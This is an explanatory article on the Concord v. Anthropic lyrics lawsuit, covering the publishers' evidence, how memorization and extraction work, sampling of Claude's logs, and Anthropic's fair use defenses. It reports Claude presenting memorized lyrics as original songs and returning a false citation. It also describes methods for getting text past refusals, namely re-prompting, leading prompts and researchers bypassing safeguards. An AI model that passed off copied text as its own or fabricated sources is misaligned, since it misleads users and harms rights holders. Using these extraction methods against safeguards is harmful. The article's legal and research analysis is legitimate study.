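# Claude and copyrighted song lyrics: the evidence in Concord v. Anthropic

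## What did the publishers record Claude writing?

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in federal court in Nashville on 18 October 2023, a group of music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for copyright infringement. They alleged that Anthropic had copied their song lyrics off the internet to train Claude, and that Claude then gave users the same lyrics almost word for word. It appeared to be the music industry's first case against a generative AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Suit Says Anthropic AI Model Copies Song Lyrics* (2023).

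The plaintiffs ("the publishers") are eight companies from three groups: Concord, Universal and ABKCO. A music publisher licenses a song's words and tune on behalf of its writers and collects the royalties. US law treats a recording of the song as a separate work, which a record label usually owns. In this case, the publishers accuse Anthropic of copying lyrics, not recordings.

The publishers filed a list of songs with the complaint, which they described in their *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) as 500 representative works. The amended complaint lists the 499 works now at issue. The case moved to the Northern District of California in June 2024, according to the docket at Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, and Judge Eumi K. Lee now presides. The publishers asked Lee in March 2026 to rule in their favour without a trial. Lee heard argument on 21 October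 2026 and had not ruled by late October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, and Sony and Warner have since sued through the same law firm, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Lyrics as property and as training text

Copyright protects lyrics much as it protects poems. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Lee's court, wrote in 2008 that "song lyrics fall within the core of copyright protection". The publishers quote this line in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

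Most people read lyrics online for free, but many of the pages they use are licensed to show them. The publishers state in their motion that they license lyrics to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, sites such as Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, and Facebook and YouTube. LyricFind and Musixmatch then sublicense them to Google and others. The lyrics of a well-known song therefore appear lawfully on many web pages, and unlawfully on some others, where a web crawler can collect them.

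Web pages are also used to train large language models such as Claude, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The developers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be several. During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty.

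Repeating these adjustments over a huge collection of text produces a program that can plausibly continue almost any passage. If the collection includes a song's lyrics, the program is trained to predict each word of them too. The parameters mostly end up holding general patterns of language, but sometimes they retain a particular text so closely that the model can generate it, which researchers call memorization.

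When someone types a prompt, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one. The choice of token usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them.

Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) quotes a passage from the publishers' filing in which Anthropic admits that it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the publishers' works. The publishers' allegation is broader and covers all 499 songs. The publishers say the material came partly from Anthropic's own scraping and partly from third-party datasets. They name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and The Pile, a public collection of texts for training language models.

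### Direct requests

The complaint concerned Claude 2, which Anthropic had released in July 2023, and the models before it. Its central exhibits showed the publishers' text of a song next to Claude's output.

In the simplest of these tests, the publishers' investigators asked Claude directly for the lyrics to "Roar" by Katy Perry, "I Will Survive" by Gloria Gaynor, "Friends in Low Places" by Garth Brooks and "You Can't Always Get What You Want" by the Rolling Stones. The publishers alleged that Claude returned an identical or nearly identical copy each time. The songs date from 1969 to 2013 and include rock, disco and country, so the behaviour was evidently not limited to one genre or decade. They are also all very famous, and a famous lyric is likely to appear on far more web pages than an obscure one.

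One difference between the columns for "I Will Survive" is misleading. At the start of the second verse, the singer owes her strength to "the Lord" in the publishers' text but draws on her own in Claude's version. Compared with the publishers' text alone, Claude's line looks like an error, as if the model had failed to reproduce the original and generated a plausible substitute.

Claude's line is the original one. Gaynor first recorded the song in 1978 with that wording, and Songfacts' *I Will Survive* prints it along with the next line, which also matches Claude's output. The religious line came later. Gaynor became a born-again Christian in the early 1980s and wanted the words to reflect her new faith when she re-recorded the song for a 1990 album. CBN's *Gloria Gaynor*, a profile from a Christian broadcaster, describes her performing this "Christian version" and quotes the line in the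 publishers' column.

So on this line the publishers compared Claude's output with the later text of the song, while Claude had reproduced the earlier one. Comparing the output with the earlier text makes the copying look closer, so the publishers' mistake, if it is one, does little to help Anthropic. A model that was improvising would be unlikely to produce the exact words of the 1978 recording. The line is also a small clue about where the text came from, since a lyric site with the 1978 version would have the same words. Anyone who counts differences between Claude's output and a publisher's file needs to know which version of the song is in the file.

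Near-verbatim output may also omit a verse or a repeated chorus but reproduce the rest accurately, or it may mix in lines that appear in no version of the song. The publishers refer in their 2026 motion to "mashups and mangled copies" of their lyrics, and they complain that Claude combines lyrics with other text.

A missing verse doesn't weaken the match in the verses that remain. Invented lines are more ambiguous. The model may have retained only part of the song, or one wrong token, picked by chance, may have led it away from the lyrics partway through. Either way, a long run of exact lines around the invented ones would still be very hard to explain without copying.

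### Requests that did not ask for lyrics

A defender of Claude could say that in all the direct requests, the user asked for lyrics and got them. This defense is weaker for the complaint's other examples, which are indirect requests.

Some prompts gave only a topic. The investigators asked Claude for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, the rock and roll singer killed in a 1959 plane crash, without naming a title or songwriter. They alleged that the output copied from "American Pie", Don McLean's 1971 song that alludes to the crash. A request for a song about moving from Philadelphia to Bel Air returned the theme song of the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*.

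These are leading prompts. There is one very famous song about Buddy Holly's death, and the journey from Philadelphia to Bel Air is the plot of the *Fresh Prince* theme, so each request identifies its song about as well as the title would. The tests show that a user could get protected lyrics from Claude without naming a song or asking for an existing one. They are much weaker evidence about what happened when a user wanted a song about heartbreak or summer, because thousands of songs fit those subjects and no single one dominates.

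The publishers still include the test in their case. Drecksler (2026) reports that in their second amended complaint, filed on 22 July 2026, they again allege that investigators received "American Pie" from a prompt that named no song.

Another 2023 prompt asked for the chords to "Daddy Sang Bass", a hit for Johnny Cash, and Claude supplied the lyrics as well. This is probably the least surprising result in the complaint. Websites for guitarists usually print chord names above the lyrics, so a model trained on many such pages will tend to produce both together. For the publishers it is still a loss, because they license lyrics for sheet music, and a page of lyrics with chords is close to that product.

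The last group of prompts asked for writing in an artist's style. Asked for work in the style of Lynyrd Skynyrd, the Southern rock band, Claude gave lines from "Sweet Home Alabama". For a prompt that invoked Louis Armstrong, it gave lines from "What a Wonderful World". Each is probably the artist's best-known song. These prompts pointed less clearly to one song than the Buddy Holly request did, since both artists recorded a great deal of material and a writer can imitate a style without borrowing a line.

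In the topic and style examples, the user had asked for something new, and Claude presented McLean's or Armstrong's familiar words as the new piece. Because no songwriter's name was attached, a user who didn't know the song might take the text for Claude's own composition and use it. Direct requests did not carry this risk, because the user had already named the song.

The publishers also object to a different kind of output, the "new" lyrics that Claude writes after training on old ones. These lyrics may contain no copied lines. The publishers' complaint about them is mainly economic. They say that machine-written songs compete with the human-written songs that made them possible. A side-by-side comparison can prove that words were copied, but it provides little evidence about whether the songs compete.

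Sorting the outputs by kind matters because a legal answer for one kind may not apply to another. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Judge Lee told the lawyers at a hearing of an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

### The refusals

The publishers acknowledged in the complaint that Claude sometimes refused requests for lyrics, but alleged that repeating the prompt often worked.

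The randomness in generation makes this allegation easy to believe. Suppose that training has made a refusal likely, though not certain, as the answer to a given prompt. One attempt may then end in an apology and the next in a full lyric, although nothing about the model has changed in between. If a single attempt succeeds one time in five, for instance, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration. The publishers did not give a rate in this form.)

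A refusal also tells us very little about what the model has memorized. Training a model to decline a request changes how it tends to reply, but the lyric may remain in the parameters, where a differently worded prompt can still draw it out. The Buddy Holly example fits this well, because a model that has learned to decline "what are the lyrics to" may still respond to "write me a song" with existing lyrics.

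The publishers also argued that a company whose model sometimes refused to give lyrics on copyright grounds must have known of the problem and had some means of controlling it. The inference about knowledge seems fair. Whether Anthropic could have made the refusals reliable in 2023 is a harder technical question, and an occasional refusal is not enough evidence to tell. In November 2023 the publishers asked the court to order "effective guardrails" in Claude, measures to stop it from outputting the lyrics even if the model had retained them.

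### From a handful of songs to 499

By March 2026 the publishers were claiming much more than a few examples they had selected. In the Concord Music Group motion, they state that Claude generated verbatim or near-verbatim copies of the lyrics to all 499 works in suit when asked directly. They say it also reproduced lyrics in response to "dozens" of indirect requests and prompts for derivative works. They also say the output often named the song it was copying.

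The publishers also hired a linguist, Professor Robert Leonard, to make a separate comparison of Claude's output with their lyrics. They say he confirmed "substantially verbatim overlap demonstrating copying". A linguist can measure overlap by laying one text beside another, but concluding that the overlap came from copying depends on ruling out the alternatives, mainly coincidence and independent composition.

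It is easy to infer copying from matching song lyrics, because nobody would write all of "Roar" by chance and Anthropic has admitted to training on at least some of the songs. The publishers rely on the legal doctrine that two works may be so "strikingly similar" that independent creation is not a serious possibility. Their argument looks very strong when Claude produces full lyrics on direct request. A short matching phrase in an otherwise new song would need more care, because songwriters share many common phrases.

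The figure of 499 out of 499 means that the publishers obtained a copy of each song at least once. It is not a success rate, because the number of attempts is missing. According to Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary of a court order from May 2025, the publishers had handed over nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs that they relied on in their pleadings, which comes to about ten for each song on the list. They declined to hand over the prompts they had not used, claiming legal privilege.

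Lawyers do this routinely, and it does not cast doubt on the outputs that the publishers did disclose, since any earlier failed attempts would not change what Claude wrote later. But without the unused prompts, nobody outside the publishers' team can work out how often Claude complied or how much effort the indirect examples took. The publishers also chose these 500 compositions themselves from the millions they own or control, so a perfect score on the list does not show how Claude would have done on an obscure song.

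The publishers' own side typed the prompts that produced the examples in the 2023 complaint. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes Anthropic's position as being that users and not Anthropic "cause any lyric outputs". The publishers have tried to add evidence about ordinary customers. Their amended complaint of April 2025 added about 13 pages of allegations about third-party users who got lyrics from Claude, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Music publishers Concord Music file amended complaint v. Anthropic* (2025).

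By the time of their 2026 motion, the publishers could cite Anthropic's own records. According to Music Business Worldwide's account of the filing, these records show Claude reproducing lyrics for users who wanted translations, chords, homework help, articles written to rank well in search engines, or new songs on a given topic. The investigators had tried prompts similar to several of these in 2023. The publishers claim that in many cases the users had not asked for existing lyrics.

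## What do the outputs show about memorization and extraction?

Song lyrics are unusually easy for a language model to memorize because nearly the same words appear on many web pages. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, say duplication makes memorization more likely, but that nobody can say in general when or why a model will memorize a text.

### How a lyric gets in and comes out

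Suppose that early in training a model receives half a line of a famous song and gives the actual next word a probability of 2 percent. The penalty is −log 0.02, or about 3.9, so the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that word more likely there. The next copy of the lyric adjusts them in the same direction. Because the lyric continues in only one way, repeated copies can push the probability of the right word to 99 percent or more, where the penalty is only about 0.01. Most half-sentences on the web continue in many different ways, so training spreads the probability among them.

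Repetition probably helps a model memorize choruses. If a page prints a chorus three times, the model trains on the same words three times, although it learns less from the later repetitions because it can predict them from the first.

A second stage of training, called finetuning, shapes a model's answers and may affect how readily it reproduces a lyric. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*, the publishers point to a finetuning dataset that Anthropic released publicly. They say it contains prompts asking for lyrics to songs at issue in the lawsuit, and they allege that Anthropic's reviewers "chose" the outputs that reproduced lyrics accurately. If so, this training would have rewarded Claude for answering lyric requests with the real words, though Claude could already have memorized those words in the first stage.

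The model produces the lyric through the same predictions. A direct request makes the song's opening word a likely first token. The model adds that word to the text, then predicts the next token from both the title and the first word. Each correct token recreates a context that occurred many times in training, which makes the next correct token likely too.

The probability that a model outputs a whole lyric correctly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small difference per token has a large effect on the full text. If a lyric has 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99, it outputs the full text about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.999 per token, it does so about 74 percent of the time.

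Repeating a prompt can also matter, because if one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, that chance is about 40 percent for ten tries and about 92 percent for fifty. The formula assumes independent tries, as when a user starts a new conversation each time.

Equal probabilities are a simplification. In a real lyric, the probability of the correct token is likely to drop at a few points, such as the start of a new verse, and stay close to 1 in between. If 290 tokens had a probability of 0.999 and the other ten had 0.8, the model would reproduce the full text about 8 percent of the time, and those ten tokens would cause most of the failures.

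The calculation is also strict, because one wrong token counts as failure. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a 300-token output would contain three wrong tokens on average, provided that the model returned to the lyric after each error. Most readers would call that the same song, and it would still be a copy under copyright law, which, as Lemley and Cooper note, does not require copies to be identical. The calculation assumes that the system chooses tokens at random. If it always took the most probable token, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.99 would produce the perfect lyric every time.

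### What a long match proves

Short matches are weak evidence of memorization. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a paper for counting runs of five words as evidence of memorization, since a competent writer of English will often produce the same five words independently. Cooper puts the usual minimum in the field at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

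Fifty tokens are enough because even a model that gave every correct token in a passage a 90 percent probability would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5 percent of the time (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). A model would rarely give probabilities anywhere near that high to every token of a text outside its training data. A complete lyric typically runs to a few hundred words, so a near-verbatim copy is very strong evidence that the model trained on the text and memorized it.

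If the publishers' comparisons are accurate, the outputs are good evidence that Anthropic also trained Claude on the works in the lawsuit that it has not admitted using. The outputs don't show which website or dataset the words came from.

Matching output isn't evidence of memorization if the words were already in the model's context. Cooper's example is a prompt that tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence from *Harry Potter*, where a perfect match shows only that the chatbot followed instructions. The same problem arises if the system has just retrieved a web page containing the text. Direct requests for lyrics mostly avoid this problem, because a title supplies a few words at most. The customer records need more care because some involve translation, and a user who wants a translation may paste in the whole song. If Claude copied the lyrics from such a prompt, the output wouldn't show whether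 its parameters contain them.

Indirect requests show that a model can output memorized text even when nobody has asked for it. The mechanism is the same as with direct requests. A topic or style makes the first words of a famous song somewhat more likely, and once the model has generated a line, the memorized lines that follow become much more likely.

Lemley and Cooper use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts to get training text out, and call unintentional reproduction "regurgitation". They say researchers have rarely studied how often regurgitation happens and understand it poorly. The investigators' leading prompts show that it can happen, but not how often.

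### How much of the catalog?

The publishers picked the works in the suit, so success on all 499 can't be used to estimate the success rate for the rest of their catalog. An estimate would require running the same test on songs chosen by a neutral rule, including obscure ones.

Researchers have come closer to this with books. They were already studying the extraction of copyrighted text when the publishers sued; Karamolegkou and colleagues published *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* in 2023. In later, far more detailed work, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training.

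The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because they could see the model's probabilities, they didn't have to run any prompt thousands of times. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries, which is equivalent to an average of about 87 percent per token.

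Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it produced nearly the whole text, a 99.2 percent match by the measure Lemley and Cooper report. When they tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, they got a new story in roughly the right style.

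This contrast is a reason not to generalize from the famous songs in the complaint. Training on a text doesn't guarantee memorization, and an obscure album track may be closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. But a failed attempt to extract lyrics doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized them, since a different prompt may succeed.

Those models lacked the training and filters of a commercial chatbot. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used thirteen books, eleven of them still under US copyright. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the total by the length of the book.

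Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8 percent from Gemini, 70.3 percent from Grok and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied without that step. They also recovered at least 94 percent of each of three other books from Claude, one of them in copyright. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text.

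These percentages come from the most successful run for each model and book, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the four companies. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama had memorized heavily, which makes the results a poor guide to the average book. The results do show that a Claude model released more than a year after the lawsuit began had memorized whole novels, even though it normally refused to recite them. Songs are much shorter than novels, so length is no reason to doubt the publishers' results. The public record contains no comparable test of Claude on a neutral selection of songs.

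### How often did ordinary users receive lyrics?

Anthropic's logs could be better evidence of memorization and extraction than any investigator's test, and in 2025 the two sides disputed how much of them the publishers should see. That March, the court ordered Anthropic to produce a representative sample of prompts and outputs from Claude.ai. Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, wrote in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that the logs covered September 2023 to March 2024 and contained hundreds of millions of records. Chen called requests for song lyrics "an exceptionally rare event".

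A rare event needs a large sample. For a very large set of records, the required size is

n = Z²(1 − p) / (E²p),

where p is the expected share of records with the event, E is the margin of error as a fraction of p, and Z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Both sides used p = 0.00006, or six requests in every 100,000 records, and disagreed about E. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed a margin of 25 percent and a million records, and the publishers a margin of 5 percent and 24.5 million. At the assumed rate, Anthropic's sample would contain about 60 lyric requests and the publishers' about 1,470.

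The publishers argued that a million records would miss rarer kinds of use that mattered to the case. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused "countless users" of asking for lyrics and were now treating such requests as very rare. Lyric requests could be both rare and numerous. At a rate of six in 100,000, every 100 million records would contain about 6,000 of them.

In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who handles the case's evidence disputes, set the sample at 5 million records. This gave a margin of error of about 11.3 percent and about 300 expected requests. She also struck a paragraph of Chen's declaration because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation, and Claude had returned a false title and false authors.

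Half of the sample had to come from the four weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. This makes the two periods easy to compare, but calculating an overall rate requires correcting for the extra weight on the early weeks.

Neither side appears to have published a rate from the sample. The parties adopted the figure of six in 100,000 only to calculate the sample size, and it concerns requests for lyrics in general. For infringement, it matters more how often Claude supplied lyrics from the songs in the lawsuit, including to users who hadn't requested them.

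Anthropic separately produced about 15,000 records from the same six months. It found them by searching for titles and lyrics of the works in suit, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). These records are useful for finding examples of copying, but they can't show how often copying occurs in ordinary use, because the search excluded nearly all conversations about anything else.

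The publishers' investigators had also used Claude during those months, so some of the logged requests were theirs. The large sample was expected to contain only about 300 lyric requests, so a few dozen from investigators would distort the result. In October 2025 van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had failed. A November order extended this requirement to the 15,000 records, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

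In December van Keulen went further and ordered the publishers to hand over all the prompts and outputs from their investigation after the suit began, including the failed attempts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports that they also had to give the total number of prompts from before and after the filing. They could keep private any prompts from before the suit that they had not relied on. According to eDiscovery Today (2026), the judge reasoned that if the publishers rely on a count of successes, they must also let Anthropic learn the "denominator", the total number of attempts.

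These orders partly fill a gap in the publishers' evidence, at least for Anthropic's lawyers. The exhibits don't show how often the investigators' prompts failed, so an investigator who succeeded on one prompt in a hundred could present the same exhibits as one who succeeded every time. Even a complete count of their attempts would measure only how Claude responded to people trying to obtain lyrics, so the random sample is better evidence of how it responded to other users.

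### Does the model itself contain a copy?

If a lyric can be extracted from a model's parameters, the parameters might already contain a copy in the legal sense. Whether they do could matter more than any single output. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model contains an infringing copy, creating or duplicating the model infringes even if no user ever asks for the song, unless a defense such as fair use applies. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that this could extend to a model.

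US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. The case for treating a model as a copy starts with the fact that when Claude produces a full lyric from a title, the information that determines those words is in its parameters. The unusual format is a weak objection, since a compressed music file doesn't look like a song either. The US Copyright Office has said that parameters can contain copies, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

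AI companies prefer to say that a model contains only statistical correlations, and Anthropic described its model this way in January 2024 when it opposed the publishers' request for an injunction. Nobody can point to the numbers in the model that store "Roar". The same prompt may produce the lyric on one try and something else on the next, whereas a compressed file produces the same song every time. Haviv and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to show that the model itself holds the text. Lemley and Cooper answer that a prompt can't supply a lyric it doesn't contain. They seem right technically, but this doesn't settle whether a text that appears only some of the time is "fixed".

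They expect courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has previously represented AI companies, including Anthropic in a different copyright case.) A lyric that the model produces on most direct requests would probably count as a copy, but one that takes thousands of attempts probably would not. The answer could differ between songs in the same model, so the missing success rates would matter here too.

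GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that memorizing lyrics inside a model is itself reproduction. European law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but according to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*, the court held that this exception covers temporary copying for analysis, not permanent memorization. GEMA had also opted out of such mining. The court found that ChatGPT's recitations of the lyrics infringed as well.

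The ruling is under appeal, and it applies European law to another company's model. An English court reached the opposite result the same month, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet decided the question. Lee may not have to decide it either, because Concord Music Group and the other publishers ask in their motion for a ruling on two other kinds of copying, during training and in Claude's output.

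## How has Anthropic defended itself, and how have the publishers and the court responded?

Anthropic argues that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, which US law permits without a license, and that users caused any copying in Claude's output. It also says that reproducing lyrics was never Claude's purpose and that the publishers have suffered no market harm. Anthropic made most of these arguments in January 2024, when it opposed the publishers' request for an injunction. It developed them in April 2026, when it asked Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

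### Was training on lyrics fair use?

US judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The defendant has to prove fair use. The second and third factors seem to weigh against Anthropic, since lyrics are creative works and the publishers say it copied all or nearly all of each one. Anthropic says these factors matter little when the aim is to learn patterns of language. Most of the dispute is about purpose and market harm.

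Anthropic (2024) argued that its use was "transformative", the legal term for a use with a new purpose or character. It said it had used the lyrics to "teach a neural network how human language works", which is not why songwriters wrote them. It relied on earlier rulings in favour of a searchable database of millions of books and a plagiarism detector built from student papers. In 2026 it compared Claude's learning to the way people absorb the themes of what they read, as Konnath reported in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026). People also memorize songs, but someone who published the words of "Roar" from memory would still need a license.

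Anthropic also says it never sought out lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic told Lee that a general-purpose model required nearly everything publicly available on the internet, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. At about 300 words each, the 499 songs in the lawsuit come to roughly 150,000 words, or less than one word in a million if each song counts once.

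The publishers answer that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them. Their evidence includes the finetuning dataset, which contains prompts for lyrics. According to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*, they also argue that lyrics are useful in training only for generating lyrics, and so have nothing to do with Claude's work on code or drug research. That seems too strong, because lyrics also contain slang, idiom and storytelling. But Anthropic would struggle to show that these particular songs made Claude better at chemistry.

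The publishers also cite Anthropic's claim that it had no particular need for their lyrics as a point against fair use. They rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol based on a photograph. The Court held that when a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the first factor probably weighs against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. In August 2026 the publishers argued that a company with no need for their lyrics has no such justification, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

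Much depends on whether Lee assesses the publishers' songs separately or the dataset as a whole. Anthropic could do without any single song, but it says it needs the web. If owners could defeat fair use by showing that their own work was dispensable, almost all of them would succeed, and little of the dataset would remain. But barring that argument entirely would let a company excuse copying any work by copying everything else too.

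The publishers respond that Anthropic can pay for their lyrics or stop using them. Anthropic said in 2024 that no developer could license enough text to train a model like Claude at any price, but it conceded in the same passage that a deal with these publishers was possible.

### The Bartz and Kadrey rulings

Anthropic relies heavily on two 2025 rulings by other judges on Lee's court, which she may follow but doesn't have to. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by authors, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that AI training would not be fair use in many circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026),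 a legal guide, explains that Chhabria's decision depended on the evidence in that case and did not approve AI training in general.

The publishers say both cases differ from theirs because neither included evidence that a model's output closely matched the authors' books. Alsup wrote that if users had received exact copies or infringing knockoffs, "this would be a different case". Chhabria wrote that market harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books. Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in Chhabria's case, wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that researchers could not extract from Meta's model.

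Those cases involved no copied output, which is a good reason not to apply the two rulings to what Claude writes. It is less clear that this affects whether training is fair use. Anthropic argues that training and output are separate uses, and that the publishers wrongly merge them. On that view, Lee could find the training fair and still hold that reciting a lyric infringes copyright. The publishers reply that the output is evidence of why Anthropic copied the lyrics.

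The publishers prefer a third ruling from 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross had copied summaries from a legal research service to build a competing research tool, and a Delaware court found this was not transformative. The comparison is strongest when Claude writes song lyrics, which compete with the publishers' product. It is weak for Claude's other work because Ross's tool did only legal research, while Claude does many kinds of tasks.

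### Who causes the copying in Claude's output?

To infringe directly, a party must have caused the copying, a requirement known as volitional conduct. Anthropic says the person who types the prompt causes the copying. In 2024 it cited a case about Cablevision, a cable company whose subscribers could record programs on hard drives the company controlled. An appeals court held in 2008 that the subscribers made the copies because they chose what to record, even though Cablevision selected the programming it offered.

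A direct request for lyrics looks a lot like pressing "record", but an indirect one doesn't, because a user who asks for a new song hasn't chosen an existing song to copy. Concord Music Group makes this point in its motion, arguing that Anthropic's theory would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested". Lee could therefore accept the defense for some outputs and reject it for others.

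The publishers also cite Ninth Circuit rulings under which a company acts volitionally if it exercises control or selects the material for copying. They say Anthropic did this by choosing its training data. But that choice affects any particular output only indirectly, and Cablevision's choice of programming was not enough to make it liable.

In August 2026 the publishers also argued that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls what Claude writes. This argument is more relevant, since a company that can block a lyric has some control over whether users receive it. But it could also leave a company with no guardrails in a better legal position than one that had tried to prevent copying.

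Anthropic also objected in 2024 that the publishers had no evidence that anyone but themselves and their agents had used prompts to obtain the lyrics from Claude. It argued that copyright owners can't infringe their own copyrights, and that showing text to its owner is not a public display or distribution.

The publishers respond that courts regularly accept investigators' evidence. In a 2018 case over TickBox TV, a streaming device, a court treated an investigator's repeated access to copyrighted content as sufficient evidence that users had access too. A rule against such evidence would make infringement very hard to prove when only the defendant holds the customer records.

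Anthropic's claim has since narrowed. According to PayAuthors, by April 2026 it was arguing that "many" of the flagged outputs came from the publishers' agents. By then, the publishers could cite Anthropic's own records of lyrics supplied to customers. For those outputs, Anthropic can still argue that the user caused the copying, but not that the copyright owner did.

### A "bug", not a "feature"

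In the 2024 filing, Anthropic said that Claude "is not designed to output copyrighted material" and that any past failure to prevent it "would have been a 'bug,' not a 'feature.'" It pointed out that its terms of service prohibited attempts to obtain infringing content, and that Claude had refused one of the publishers' requests for "I Will Survive" on copyright grounds. It also argued that nobody would use an advanced AI model to find lyrics that were free on many websites.

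According to Anthropic, most of the texts Claude reproduced had escaped deduplication, the removal of repeated copies from training data. This fits the evidence that models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Anthropic also called the publishers' tests "attacks", a word it took from their own expert. The word may fit some prompts, but it doesn't fit a plain request for the lyrics to "Roar".

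Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that Claude should not recite lyrics. The publishers quote him as saying publicly that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content", and as testifying that they shouldn't "because it's—it's against the law".

The testimony supports Anthropic's account of what it wanted, but it makes verbatim output harder to defend as fair use. It doesn't settle the legal question, because Amodei's opinion doesn't bind Judge Lee and the statement is too broad as law, since a short quotation from a copyrighted work can be legal.

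Calling the copying a fault would not excuse it, because a direct infringer can be liable without intending to infringe. Intent matters more for damages. Without proof of actual loss, a court can award up to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The "bug" argument also helps Anthropic's fair use defense by supporting the claim that the purpose of training was to learn language. The publishers say that Anthropic's internal records prove the opposite, and they have redacted many of the relevant pages from the public version of their motion.

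### Have the publishers lost anything?

The publishers say Claude competes with licensed lyric sites by supplying the same lyrics. Anthropic answered in 2024 that the publishers' economist cited no data and did not claim that license fees had fallen since Claude's release. In September 2026 it cited expert analysis concluding that Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics.

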